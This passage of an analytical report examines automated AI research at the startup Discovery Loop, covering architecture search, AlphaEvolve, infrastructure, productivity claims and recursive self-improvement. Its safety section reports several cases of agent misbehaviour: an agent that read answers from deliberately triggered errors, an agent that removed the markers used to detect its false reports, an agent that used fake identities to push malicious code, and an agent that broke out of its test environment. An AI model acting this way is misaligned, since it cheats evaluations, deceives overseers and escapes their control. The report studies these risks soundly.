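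Zoph and Le had also compared their controller with random search, and the controller did clearly better. Both findings can be right, because they concern different search spaces, and Li and Talwalkar's random search used its compute better by stopping weak designs early. But they suggest that much of the later success came from the experts who chose the building blocks, since even a crude search will find a good design if most designs in the space are good.

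*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020), which Le co-wrote, tested what happens without those building blocks. Its system wrote whole learning algorithms as short programs with three parts, to set up the memory, make a prediction and learn from the answer. It could use 65 operations, nearly all familiar from high-school mathematics, and it started with empty programs. In each cycle it picked a small random group of programs, copied the best one, usually made one random change to the copy and removed the oldest program from the population. Each processor core could test 2,000 to 10,000 programs a second because the test problems were tiny.

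Good programs are very rare in such a space. On the easy task of fitting a straight line, about one random program in ten million matched a standard method, and evolution was five times as efficient as random search. On problems with curved relationships, random search found nothing, while evolution produced a neural network and the backpropagation code that trains it. In a larger experiment, the best evolved algorithm distinguished between pairs of CIFAR-10 classes with 84.06 percent accuracy, compared with 82.22 percent for a hand-designed two-layer network. Evolution had added several techniques that people already used, such as averaging the weights over training.

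This partly answers Li and Talwalkar. The search method matters a great deal when good candidates are rare, as they presumably are in a search for new discoveries. However, AutoML-Zero was compared with a very simple network, and its language could not express some of the techniques behind the best image models of the time. People also had to work out what the evolved code did, and sometimes rewrite a line by hand before they could tune it for a new task.

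The algorithms also adapted to the conditions of the search. When Real and colleagues allowed only a short training time, all 30 runs evolved a learning rate that shrinks during training, a standard technique for learning quickly. With ten times as much training, only 3 of 30 did. A company that wants quick experiments should therefore expect some of its discoveries to work well mainly when training is short.

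### Why small gains can disappear

The Evolved Transformer also had trouble outside the setting that produced it. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Fedus, Narang and colleagues (2021) rebuilt dozens of published changes to the Transformer in one shared codebase and trained the resulting models at similar size or computational cost, mostly around 223 million parameters. Most of the changes did not help much. The Evolved Transformer scored 26.58 BLEU on English-to-German translation, the task So and colleagues had used in their search, while the baseline scored 26.62. It was better than the baseline on a set of language-understanding tasks but much worse at summarising news. It ran 12 percent slower than the baseline, even though it needed 11 percent fewer arithmetic operations per step.

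Fedus and colleagues used the same training settings for every design, which may have favoured the standard one. To test this, they tried 25 configurations of one disappointing variant. Only two improved on its first result, and neither matched the baseline. They also asked the inventors of twelve techniques to check the team's code, and all six who replied confirmed that it was correct. The baseline already included two small improvements to the original Transformer, which may have reduced the gains from some other changes.

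Most of the changes that helped were simple, made the model larger or slower, or came from the same codebase that Fedus and colleagues used. SwiGLU, a small change that Noam Shazeer had proposed the year before, lowered the final loss on held-out text, a measure of how badly the model predicts, from 1.838 to 1.789 with almost no reduction in speed. The importance of the codebase partly supports Discovery Loop's strategy of being its own first customer. A change that works only in the company's own software is still useful there, but the company could not assume that it would help anyone else.

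Even within one codebase, a gain on a small model may disappear on a large one. Suppose a standard design's avoidable error falls as *N*^−0.10, where *N* is the model's size as a multiple of the small test model, and a modified design's falls as 0.95 × *N*^−0.09. The modification cuts the error by 5 percent on the small model, where *N* is 1, and by 2.8 percent on a model ten times the size. The two designs are equal when 0.95 × *N*^0.01 = 1, at about 169 times the original size. Beyond that the modified design has the higher error, but an agent that tested only the small model would still have recommended it.

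This can happen in several ways. A built-in preference for nearby words may help a small model that struggles to learn which words matter, but not a large one, which learns this from its data. A change that speeds up early learning looks excellent in a short training run but may make no difference by the end of a long one. Deeper networks can also become unstable in ways that shallow ones don't.

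Zhao, Lu and colleagues at Tencent (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the comparison with 19 newer changes and models of 1.2 billion parameters, scoring each model on twelve tests of knowledge and reasoning. They trained the unmodified baseline three times with different random seeds, and its average score varied from 48.2 to 48.5 percent. At the usual 5 percent significance threshold, about one of 19 useless changes would pass by luck, so they used a threshold 19 times stricter. Only two changes passed, with gains of 0.9 and 0.7 points. A third, which So, Le and others had found through a later architecture search, gained 0.5 points and did not pass.

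At 3 billion parameters, training broke down for one of the two winners in all three attempts, each time between steps 2,800 and 3,500. The other promising changes that finished training still beat the baseline, but their ranking changed, even though the model was only two and a half times as large. Small experiments seem useful for discarding bad ideas but much less reliable for choosing among good ones.

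The choice of score matters too. One change to attention, the mechanism a Transformer uses to weigh the other words in a text, raised the loss by only 2.4 percent but cut the average test score by 16 points. An evaluator that used only loss would have rated the change as slightly harmful when it had ruined the model. Zhao and colleagues, like Fedus and colleagues, did not tune the settings for each change, so tuning might fix some of the failures.

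Discovery Loop can reduce these risks by testing promising changes at several sizes and tracking how the results change with size, but this soon becomes expensive. If one full-size run costs as much as 1,000 small ones, confirming the best five of 10,000 small experiments at full size adds 50% to the cost.

### When language models write the candidates

Random changes to a program usually break it or do nothing, which is why AutoML-Zero had to try so many. A language model can read the program and propose an edit that has some reason to work. Google DeepMind used this idea in AlphaEvolve, which it announced in May 2025.

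An engineer gives AlphaEvolve a working program, marks the parts it may change and writes an evaluator. AlphaEvolve selects some earlier versions of the program from a database and puts them in a prompt, with their scores, for Google's Gemini models. A fast model generates many suggested edits, and a stronger one generates fewer but better ones. AlphaEvolve runs each edited program, scores it and stores the result, and the better programs are more likely to appear in later prompts. The evolutionary part is much like Real and colleagues' method, except that a language model suggests the changes instead of making them at random.

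Sequoia Capital's *DeepMind’s Pushmeet Kohli on AI’s Scientific Revolution*, an interview with DeepMind's vice president of research, describes two of the company's results: a better method for multiplying matrices than one that had not been improved on in fifty years, and a rule for scheduling work in data centres. The scheduling rule is ordinary code that an engineer can read, so it is easier to check than AutoML-Zero's tangled programs.

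Google DeepMind reported that the scheduling rule recovers an average of 0.7 percent of Google's worldwide computing resources. AlphaEvolve also made one important part of Gemini's training software 23 percent faster, which cut total training time by 1 percent. Amdahl's law again explains the difference, since that part must have taken up only about 5 percent of the original training time.

Google itself was the first to benefit, since Gemini models helped make Gemini cheaper to train. At Google's size, saving 1 percent of a training run or 0.7 percent of its total computing capacity is worth a great deal of money. Discovery Loop would save far less from the same percentages, so it needs larger gains or many more of them.

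These savings also avoid most of the problems with small test models. An engineer can time a piece of training software on the real chip, at the size the company will use, and a faster version that gives the same answers is better. Testing a new architecture, by contrast, requires a long and expensive training run. If Discovery Loop's experience is similar, its agents will improve its infrastructure before its models.

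Researchers elsewhere are now working on the search itself. K-Search, a system from Berkeley AI-Driven Research, uses a language model to speed up programs for graphics chips, and it separates planning the changes from writing the code. This helps with changes that need several steps, and it should make the search less likely to abandon a good plan because the first attempt at the code was clumsy. The group's SkyDiscover software splits the discovery loop into interchangeable parts, such as generating solutions, evaluating them and selecting the best, so that researchers can compare methods on the same problems.

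A strong language model may find a good answer simply by trying a thousand times, with no record of earlier attempts and no evolution. To show that its loop adds something, Discovery Loop would have to beat that baseline with the same model and compute, which would be the modern equivalent of Li and Talwalkar's test. It has not published such a comparison.

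## What it has built and what it reports

In his December post, Dean writes that within days of the launch Discovery Loop organised its work around four tools of its own: a version control system, a distributed file system, a cluster scheduler and a coding harness. To test an idea, an agent needs to edit code, get machines to run it on and store the results. The tools were presumably early versions, since storage software usually takes years to become reliable.

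Free versions of all four exist, and most startups use them. Dean says the reason for building new ones is control over the company's code changes and experiments. He does not explain where the existing tools fell short, but thousands of agents would probably strain them.

### Four tools for thousands of agents

A version control system records every change to code, so that many people can work on it at once and undo mistakes. In Git, the most common one, a developer makes changes on a separate branch and saves related edits together as a commit. The developer then opens a pull request to ask colleagues to review the work before it joins the main version (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, 2026).

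This routine suits ten people better than a thousand agents. If any two changes made on the same day have a one in a thousand chance of conflicting, ten changes a day form 45 pairs and produce a conflict about every three weeks. A thousand changes form 499,500 pairs and produce about 500 conflicts a day. If the tests take ten minutes and run on one change at a time, they also limit the company to adding 144 changes a day to the main version, unless it tests them in batches.

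Most experimental changes fail and should stay out of the main version, but agents need a record of them to avoid repeating them. Git can keep the code of a failed experiment, but developers usually store its score in a separate program. Discovery Loop may want to keep the two together. Zed, which makes a code editor, is also developing version control that tracks individual edits, partly for work with agents.

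A distributed file system spreads files over many machines but lets programs use them as if they were on one disk. Saved models probably take up much of the space. Training software commonly stores about 12 bytes for each parameter, four for its value and eight for two running averages that guide the training. Each saved copy of a model with a billion parameters takes about 12 gigabytes, so 1,000 experiments that each save ten copies fill about 120 terabytes.

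Agents also create huge numbers of small files, because each needs its own copy of the code. The Google File System, which Ghemawat helped design, used a single computer to track every file. That worked for a modest number of very large files but limited the system as the number of files grew. A new system could let a thousand agents share one copy of the code and store only the lines each agent changes.

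A cluster scheduler decides which job runs on which machines, and when. Suppose a company has 100 servers with eight chips each, and the scheduler places 100 one-chip jobs on 100 different servers. Then 700 chips are idle, but a job that needs all eight chips of one server can't start. Packing the small jobs onto 13 servers would leave 87 free for large ones. A loop often mixes small and large jobs, because it runs short benchmarks alongside long training runs.

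The case for a custom tool is probably strongest for the scheduler. Ordinary schedulers rank jobs by priority, size and waiting time. If Dean wants to compare each experiment's expected value with the compute it uses, as he proposed at Stanford in August, the scheduler has to use an estimate of that value.

It also has to deal with crashes. If each machine fails about once in 1,000 days, a cluster of 1,000 machines has about one failure a day. According to 张, Dean said at Startup School that agents can already work for days or even weeks on some problems, so a crash could destroy a lot of work. In Huxiu's summary, he suggested that such agents should borrow from the design of distributed systems, perhaps with a common framework for recovering from faults. MapReduce provided such a framework for data processing.

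The fourth tool, the coding harness, is the software that gives a model its files, tools and instructions and runs the code it writes. Many harnesses centre on one person directing one agent or a few. Dean writes in the post that Discovery Loop's is "organized around collaboration", but does not explain what that means. He added a little detail at a Stanford conference on AI, where he gave the closing keynote and then spoke with Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist and investor in the company. 刘, reporting on the event on 6 November, describes an internal framework in which researchers and agents work together. Dean said that architecture search once needed complicated programs to define what the algorithm could try, but that a researcher can now describe the goal in ordinary language.

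Agents also need to know what other agents are doing. If 100 agents each pick one of 100 promising edits at random, they will try only about 63 different ones on average. The other picks are duplicates, much like the redundant code volunteers added to TensorFlow. A shared list of who is trying what would let the agents cover all 100.

A team of 43 has to maintain these four complicated systems as well as do research, and a fault in any of them could spoil experiments without anyone noticing. For example, a file system that occasionally served old data could make a useless change look good. But the company's agents can edit every part of the software it owns, and an evaluator can measure the speed of file systems and schedulers. Dean says some of the company's loops work on its infrastructure.

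### One change through all four

Dean has not described how a single change moves through the system, but it might go like this. An agent must train a small language model with less compute. The harness gives it the training code and notes on earlier attempts, two of which failed because they reduced the learning rate too early. The agent writes twelve lines of code to reduce the rate later and more steeply. The version control system stores them on a new branch, along with the agent's reasons for the change.

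The agent then requests three training runs with different random seeds, each on eight chips for two hours. The scheduler puts them ahead of a less promising job and finds three free servers at midnight. The file system lets all three runs read the same copy of the training text, and the training program saves its progress there every ten minutes. One server crashes after 75 minutes. The scheduler moves that run to another server, which continues from the progress saved at 70 minutes, so the run loses about five minutes of work instead of 75.

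The runs finish shortly after two in the morning. In a similar example, Dean told Li that if an experiment ends at two, a researcher may not see the result until eight, while an automated system can analyse it and start the next experiment immediately. Here, the harness sends the results to the evaluator, which finds that the new version needs 4 percent less compute in all three runs.

By then forty other changes have been merged into the main version. The version control system applies the twelve lines to the latest code, and the scheduler runs the tests again. If the gain holds and a reviewer approves, every later experiment starts from the improved code. Otherwise the branch is kept as a record of a failure. If a model behaves strangely a week later, an engineer can trace which code, data and machines produced it. With four separate products, someone would have to build the links between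 them.

### What 5,000 loops could mean

Dean writes that the company has run more than 5,000 automated improvement loops, in which agents work on its models, its infrastructure and "subproblems for future directions". His job at Google ended at midnight before 7 August, according to 刘, and the post appeared 117 days later. Over that period, 5,000 loops would average about 43 a day, or one for each current team member.

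The figure is hard to interpret because Dean does not define a loop. Zoph and Le's first architecture search, in 2016, tested 12,800 designs. If each test counts as a loop, that search alone ran more than twice as many loops as Discovery Loop has. If the whole search counts as one loop, Discovery Loop has done the equivalent of 5,000 such searches. Dean also does not say how many loops succeeded, how much they improved or how much compute they used.

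In the Stanford keynote, Dean said that about 20 automated improvement loops were running, mostly to study how to speed up experiments and how a system can learn from earlier ones. The average number of loops running equals the number started per day multiplied by their average length in days. If 20 was typical of the whole period, the average loop lasted 20/43 of a day, or about eleven hours. But the number may have changed a great deal over four months, and Dean may have meant 20 continuing projects, each of which ran about 250 loops.

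Dean also claims that the company runs experiments at a scale "on par with much larger organizations", but again gives no number. A count of experiments would not be enough to judge this, because they vary so much in size. An AutoML-Zero test took less than a millisecond, while a single training run can occupy hundreds of chips for weeks. In August, Discovery Loop promised thousands of experiments in parallel. With 20 loops running, each would need to run 50 experiments at a time for the total to reach even 1,000.

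### Ten times as productive at what?

The boldest claim in the post is that the company is, "based on various metrics", at least ten times as productive per person as "what we have seen elsewhere". Dean doesn't say what the metrics are or where "elsewhere" is. He may mean Google, where the founders spent most of their careers. But as a new company, it has advantages over Google that are unrelated to automated research, such as few meetings, no billion-user products to keep running and a small staff chosen from thousands of applicants.

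Dean said at Stanford that his long-term goal is to make experts in other fields 20 to 50 times as productive, which 刘 calls unproven. The tenfold figure is a claim about the company's own staff today, so it is not evidence that an outside chemist would see a similar gain.

Two studies of programmers show that AI's measured effect on output depends heavily on the metric. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had told them to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, and the company reached its goal in the tenth month.

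He and his colleagues then compared each developer's output with that person's earlier output, and with the same month's output from coworkers whose AI use had not changed. They found a gain of about 1.5 times. The rest of the doubling occurred among all developers at once, and the researchers could not tell from the data how much of it came from AI. The developers did not seem to be gaming the target, since the typical pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and the share of changes later reversed did not rise.

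Each reviewer had to handle about twice as many pull requests. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39 to 21 percent. Spending on one of the main AI tools rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month in nine months. Output per person does not include that cost, so a company that gives each researcher a great deal of compute can look very productive by that measure. The gain was 44 percent in code repositories created since 2022 but only about 12 percent in older ones, which is encouraging for Discovery Loop because all its own code is new. He and his colleagues say their checks do not show what the added code was worth.

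Demirer and colleagues tracked developers' output through to published releases. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and matched each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. Developers who used all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, wrote 17.3 times as many lines of code. They made 2.8 times as many commits and 2.5 times as many pull requests, but worked on only 1.5 times as many projects and published 1.3 times as many releases. Depending on the measure, the gain for the same group could be accurately reported as more than tenfold or as 30 percent.

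Their explanation is that code and human effort are poor substitutes for each other. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where zero would mean that extra code is useless without extra human work. If code *X* and human effort *H* both start at 1 and count equally, output at one stage is

*Y* = (½*X*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

Doubling the code raises output by 21 percent, and even an unlimited amount of code raises it by only 26 percent. The gains are small because software passes through several stages and the losses add up across them.

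New apps became more common in three of the four app marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them. The new apps may have been poor, or people may not have found them yet. In *AI boosts worker productivity*, Eastwood reports Demirer's advice that companies first shrink their teams and then move people to the stages where work piles up. Discovery Loop already has a small team, and an automatic evaluator removes some of the waiting.

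Neither study measured a company like Discovery Loop. Demirer and colleagues did not cover software that companies build only for themselves, such as a faster training program, which is useful even if nobody else downloads it. A tenfold gain in useful research is therefore possible, but a tenfold gain in code or experiments is much easier to achieve, and Dean's wording could mean either.

### Figures an outsider could check

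He and his colleagues could not share the company's private data, but they named their metric and baseline, gave the number of developers and published their analysis code. Discovery Loop could do something similar without revealing its methods. It would need to define when each of the 5,000 loops starts and ends, then report how many produced a change that passed a fresh test and stayed in use. Reporting how long a loop typically ran and how much compute it used would show whether these were quick code edits or serious experiments.

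To support the productivity claim, the company would have to name its metrics and comparison group, and report compute alongside staff time. Chip-hours per month and the size of its largest training run would largely answer the question of scale. An outside evaluator could also examine the private records. 刘 reports that METR, which evaluates AI systems, did this at Anthropic and estimated that progress by Anthropic's models on well-specified tasks had become about 1.9 times as fast, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

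The most useful figure Discovery Loop could publish would be the compute that its August code and its December code each need to train a model of the same size to the same error. If the loops had halved that compute, it would matter much less whether there had been 5,000 of them or 50.

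## AI that improves AI: the evidence and the risks

If Discovery Loop halved the compute it needs to train a model, it could run twice as many experiments to find further savings. Some researchers and executives expect gains like this to build on one another until AI improves faster than people can follow. Dean expects automation to speed up research greatly but has publicly rejected the idea that it could do so without limit.

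### What Dean means by self-improvement

Dean explained his view most fully at the autumn conference at Stanford, where Li complained that people in Silicon Valley use the term "recursive self-improvement" too loosely. 刘 reports that Dean gave the example of a model that reads MRI scans. An AI system could steadily improve the model by trying many designs and keeping the most accurate. Dean calls this self-improvement, but not strictly recursive, because the AI system gets no better at proposing designs. The process becomes recursive when the results also improve the AI system, which can then find further improvements to itself.

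Li gave the example of a cook who ruins the first omelette and makes an edible one on the tenth attempt. The cook has improved, and if the practice also makes the cook better at learning other things, the improvement is recursive. Dean thought people improve in both ways.

He told Li that even a fully automated system must train models, save data and analyse results before it can choose the next experiment, and that this always takes time. In his view, how far the process can go is a question for practical research.

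Other accounts of the plan are bolder. *Our Investment in Discovery Loop*, the announcement from Radical Ventures, one of the lead investors, describes a loop that runs "all without human intervention". *Four Top Google Scientists Are Leaving to Start Their Own AI Company* (Small, 2026), which draws on the Wired interview, also describes experiments with no human in the loop. But Dean told Wired that people would develop ideas together with the early systems. The remarks to The New York Times that Axios and Fortune repeated were about financial freedom, not self-improvement.

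People use "AI that improves AI" to describe three different activities, which causes some confusion. In the first, agents make software such as a library or a scheduler faster but don't change the models. In the second, agents improve how the next model is trained, for example by providing better data, while people still set the goal and decide whether to use the result. In the third, each model would plan, train and approve its successor in a continuing cycle without people.

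In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) similarly sorted 1,250 papers by what the system improves and how far people remain involved. They found that researchers use words such as "self-refine" and "self-evolve" for very different ambitions. Dean has reported work by Discovery Loop on software and models, but he has not claimed a cycle that runs without people. In August, Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* reported that the industry had not achieved one, because people still chose the research goals and checked the results.

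### When gains compound and when they fade

A simple model shows what such a cycle would need in order to take off. Suppose a system's ability at AI research doubles in the first 12 months. Each doubling makes later research *s* times faster, but also makes the next doubling *r* times harder. The *n*th doubling then takes

12 × (*r*/*s*)ⁿ⁻¹ months

Each doubling takes less time than the last if *r* is smaller than *s*, and more time if *r* is larger, though the system keeps improving in both cases.

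| Assumptions | 1st doubling (months) | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *r* = 1.5, *s* = 2 | 12 | 9 | 6.8 | 5.1 | 0.9 |
| *r* = 2, *s* = 2 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| *r* = 3, *s* = 2 | 12 | 18 | 27 | 40.5 | 461 |
| *r* = 1.5, *s* = 1.4 | 12 | 12.9 | 13.8 | 14.8 | 22.3 |
| *r* = 1.5, *s* = 2, with 3 months of each doubling fixed | 12 | 9.8 | 8.1 | 6.8 | 3.7 |

Taken literally, the top row leads to an infinite number of doublings within four years. Dean's objection explains why that can't happen. If training and testing take three months of every doubling, however clever the system is, no doubling can be shorter than that. But this limit still allows four doublings a year, which would make the system sixteen times better every year and leave very little time for careful testing.

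Compute also limits progress. A system that is twice as good at research still has to wait for the same chips, so research might go only 1.4 times faster. In that case the gains slowly fade, even though ideas are no harder to find than in the top row.

Nobody has measured *r* well for AI research, but computer chips offer a rough comparison. Bloom, Jones and colleagues calculated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the density of chips now takes more than 18 times as much research effort as it did in the early 1970s. Density doubled about every two years, or roughly 20 times over the period they studied, so each doubling was only about 15 percent harder than the one before. With an *r* that low, gains in AI would compound even if *s* were 1.4. But AI may be quite different from chips, and parts of it may already be short of easy ideas. The Tencent researchers who tested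 19 recent changes to the Transformer found only two that clearly helped.

### Evidence from the large laboratories

The best outside evidence of a speed-up comes from Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which used some of the company's internal data and interviews, compared how fast Anthropic's models improved on well-specified tasks before and after October 2025, starting from March 2024. The later pace was about 1.9 times the earlier one, and even the low end of METR's range would be a clear acceleration. METR thinks the use of AI in research was very likely an important reason for the speed-up.

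Two periods are not enough to show that the gains are compounding. Coding agents became much more useful around the end of 2025, which could have raised the pace just once. If the gains were compounding, the next period would be faster again. According to 刘, METR also found that AI cannot yet do important research on its own in the key stages of model training.

Outsiders cannot fully check how much AI contributed, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. The company said this evidence could help other developers move faster. In a separate review, METR said Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. On 10 November Anthropic announced that it had reached the threshold its safety policy sets for AI-accelerated progress. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and the models it expects to build, not on what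 it had seen current models do.

OpenAI's figures also show that progress in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, has accelerated sharply. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI published a record of how well its models predicted company code they had not seen before. METR then calculated, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), that the error had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which predict a model's error from its size, data and compute, would suggest a slowdown.

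This is a striking result, but the error rate alone doesn't show whether the improvement came from AI, human researchers or better data. OpenAI wrote that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, so it apparently expects AI's largest contribution to come later. A model can also get much better at predicting one company's code without improving as much at other tasks.

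AI agents have done well at some safety research too. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had agents at Anthropic do research on alignment, which means making models behave as their developers intend. The agents reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

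This experiment is closer to Discovery Loop's plan than METR's studies are, because the agents did the research themselves and the models were small enough for a startup to train. But somebody had already identified each failure and found a way to measure it, so the experiment gives little idea of how agents would do with a failure that nobody has noticed.

Smaller organisations have also run loops in which an agent improves itself. In 2025 Sakana AI and the University of British Columbia built the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own software and keeps a family tree of the versions. According to Sakana AI's *The Next Paradigm of Artificial Intelligence*, the agent raised its score by 30 percentage points, more than doubling it, on SWE-bench, a test of fixing bugs in real software. The agent's language model did not change, so the gain came from changes to its coding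 harness. This loop fits Dean's definition of recursion, since a better coder is also better at rewriting itself, but the unchanged model presumably limits how much the agent can improve.

In early 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, showed that one person with one agent can run such a loop. He had the agent tune the training of a small language model, and over about 700 experiments it found some 20 changes that helped. Together, they cut the training time of a larger version of the model by about 11 percent. However, the model he trained was far too weak to replace the agent that tuned it.

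### Choosing which research to do

Agents do much worse when they have to judge an idea before anyone has tested it. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton gave models 92 pairs of proposals for safety research and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60 percent of the time, compared with the researchers' estimate of 77 percent for people.

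With only 92 pairs, a score of 60 percent is barely better than guessing. Someone tossing a coin would do at least as well about 4 percent of the time, and the chance that at least one of several models would do so by luck is higher. In November, Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* (2026). Two scored near chance and one scored below it. The test is too small to prove that models have become worse at this, but it shows no sign of improvement, even though the same generation of models has made enormous progress in mathematics.

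Small differences in judges' accuracy add up when there are many proposals. In a knockout contest between 16 ideas, the best idea must win four comparisons. A judge who is right 77 percent of the time picks the best idea in 35 percent of contests, while one who is right 60 percent of the time picks it in only 13 percent. Random choice would pick it in 6 percent. Discovery Loop can partly avoid this problem by running the experiments instead of predicting their results, but that is practical only when experiments are cheap.

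Sakana AI had met the same difficulty with an earlier system, the AI Scientist. The company released it in August 2024 and said it could automate machine-learning research from the first idea to the finished paper, for about $15 a paper. The system also reviewed its own work. According to *Jeff Dean Left Google After 27 Years to Automate the Scientific Method* (2026), a blog post by the software company Pinggy, independent evaluators found that the AI Scientist often mistook well-known ideas for new ones because it searched the literature by simple keywords, and that its automated reviewer missed serious flaws. Joeran Beel and colleagues, who tested the system in 2025, also found that coding errors ruined five of its twelve experiments.

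Sakana has answered part of this criticism. In 2025 it submitted three papers by a second version of the system to a workshop at a major machine-learning conference, with the organisers' agreement. Human reviewers gave one of them an average of 6.33 out of 10, high enough for acceptance, and Sakana then withdrew it as planned. However, workshops accept a much larger share of papers than the main conference, and Sakana's staff had chosen which three to submit. The coding errors matter less now because today's models write far better code. The evaluators' doubts about judging novelty still seem justified, and TASTE gives another reason for them.

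Discovery Loop's first field avoids much of this problem because an agent only has to test whether a training method works better than the current one, not whether it is new. The agent still has to choose what to investigate next, which takes the kind of judgment that TASTE measures.

### What carries over to 43 people

A small company can benefit from the large laboratories' progress without repeating their work. When a developer releases a better model, every customer can use it in agents the same day. Discovery Loop has said it will use frontier models, so its loops should improve with each release. Karpathy's experiment and the Darwin Gödel Machine suggest that a few people with a good evaluator can improve training code and harnesses at modest cost.

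The speed-up that METR measured at Anthropic is much harder to copy. Anthropic can use unreleased models and test ideas in very large training runs. It also learns from records of how its staff work with agents. Discovery Loop, with 43 people, has fewer such records and probably far less compute. If compute limits the value of better ideas, *s* is lower for Discovery Loop than for its larger rivals, and its gains are more likely to fade.

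Who owns the models also affects whether the loop is recursive. If Discovery Loop's agents run on another company's model, they can improve the software around that model and the training of smaller models, but not the model itself. Most of the system that proposes the experiments would then stay the same, as in Dean's MRI example. The loop would be fully recursive only if the company trained a model good enough to do the research and then used it to build a better one. Dean writes that agents are improving "our models", but has not said how large these models are or whether the agents run on them.

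### Why testing could fall behind

The main safety argument is that AI research may speed up more than the work of checking its results. A team that needs two months to test each new model can easily keep up with one model a year, but if a new model arrives every month, the team can test only six of the year's twelve. A company can hire more testers and let agents run the routine tests, but some problems appear only after weeks of use. Someone also has to think of tests for abilities that earlier models did not have.

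The delay matters more if each model helps to build the next. By the time testers find a fault in one model, it may already have written training data, code and even tests for its successors. Alex Cloud and colleagues showed in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) that a trait can pass between models through data that seems unrelated to it. They trained a model on lists of numbers written by another model that preferred owls, and the first model came to prefer owls too. The effect depended on both models starting from the same or very similar weights, so the danger is greater when a company keeps updating one model than when it trains a new one from scratch.

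Evaluators become less reliable as the agents they score become more capable. *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a post by the blogger bhavsarpratik, describes an agent that could not solve a task honestly, so it wrote a solver that crashed on purpose. The error messages contained the answers, which the agent read and submitted. Researchers discovered this only later, in the records of the run. The post reports that stronger models cheat more often and in subtler ways. In a similar case, the Darwin Gödel Machine's agent removed the markers that researchers were using to detect its false reports.

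Human approval is a weaker safeguard if an agent can influence the person who gives it. In August the UK's AI Security Institute described an Anthropic agent that created fake identities and tried to persuade a real developer to approve malicious code. The institute had given the agent unusual freedom for a cybersecurity test, and Axios reports no known harm. An agent that improves its own company's software would also need a reviewer to approve its changes, and that reviewer may have hundreds of other changes to check.

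Competition discourages companies from slowing down to check their models. During a two-month pause, a rival whose ability doubles every year gains 12 percent, while one whose ability doubles every three months gains 59 percent. Managers would therefore be under the most pressure to cut testing when models were changing fastest.

The argument for these risks depends on research speeding up more than oversight, which METR's estimate for Anthropic makes plausible. It can hold even if acceleration is finite and people remain in the cycle. The argument is weaker for narrow systems. A loop that improves an MRI reader can produce a bad one that endangers patients, but it gives no new abilities to the agents that run the loop.

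### The case for automating research anyway

Automated research could also help with the testing. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues' agents reduced harmful behaviour, and similar agents could write new tests or search a model for hidden faults. If these agents improve as fast as the models they check, oversight might keep up. Slower research would also make patients wait longer for treatments that AI could have helped to find.

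Dean made a similar argument in August, when Dawn Song told him about an agent that had broken out of its test environment. According to 刘, Dean replied that the great majority of uses are good, including in medicine and education, and that such models let ordinary people do things they could not do before. He accepted that an AI that finds software vulnerabilities helps attackers as well as defenders.

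The reply is strongest for problems that people can already measure. The agents in Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues' study had a score to improve, but safety researchers worry most about failures that a capable model might hide from its evaluators. TASTE used proposals for safety research, so its results suggest that agents can't yet be trusted to choose what their own field should study. People would still have to make those choices and can't make them much faster than before.

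The medical benefits may also arrive later than the risks. Dean told Li that biomedicine and materials science usually need physical experiments, while machine learning and hardware design do not. If that is right, automation will speed up AI research well before it speeds up most medicine. Some medical gains, such as a better MRI reader, do not need recursive self-improvement, so a company could pursue them and still move slowly on making its own agents more capable.

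### Which proposals would reach the company

On 28 July 2026, eight days before Dean announced Discovery Loop, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter places no duty on any company, but it concerns the same kind of work that Discovery Loop has chosen as its first field. Tools for pacing AI would probably have to track something that governments can observe, such as large groups of chips. Discovery Loop rents its chips from Google, so a rule for cloud providers could affect it even if it were too small to fall under a rule for laboratories.

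Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made more detailed proposals in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He opposes a general pause but wants legislation that would require frontier laboratories to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators on their premises. The government could block risky training. A laboratory would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. In the growth model above, this would add two or three months to every doubling, which makes little difference if a doubling takes a year but roughly halves the pace if it takes three months.

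Whether this would apply to Discovery Loop depends on how a law defined a frontier laboratory. For example, California's SB 53, passed in 2025, covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, but its heaviest duties apply only to those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Discovery Loop did not exist in the previous year, so those duties would not apply to it for now. But it could afford to reach the compute threshold. If a chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second and costs $3 an hour, 10²⁶ operations cost about $83 million, or 7 percent of the company's seed round.

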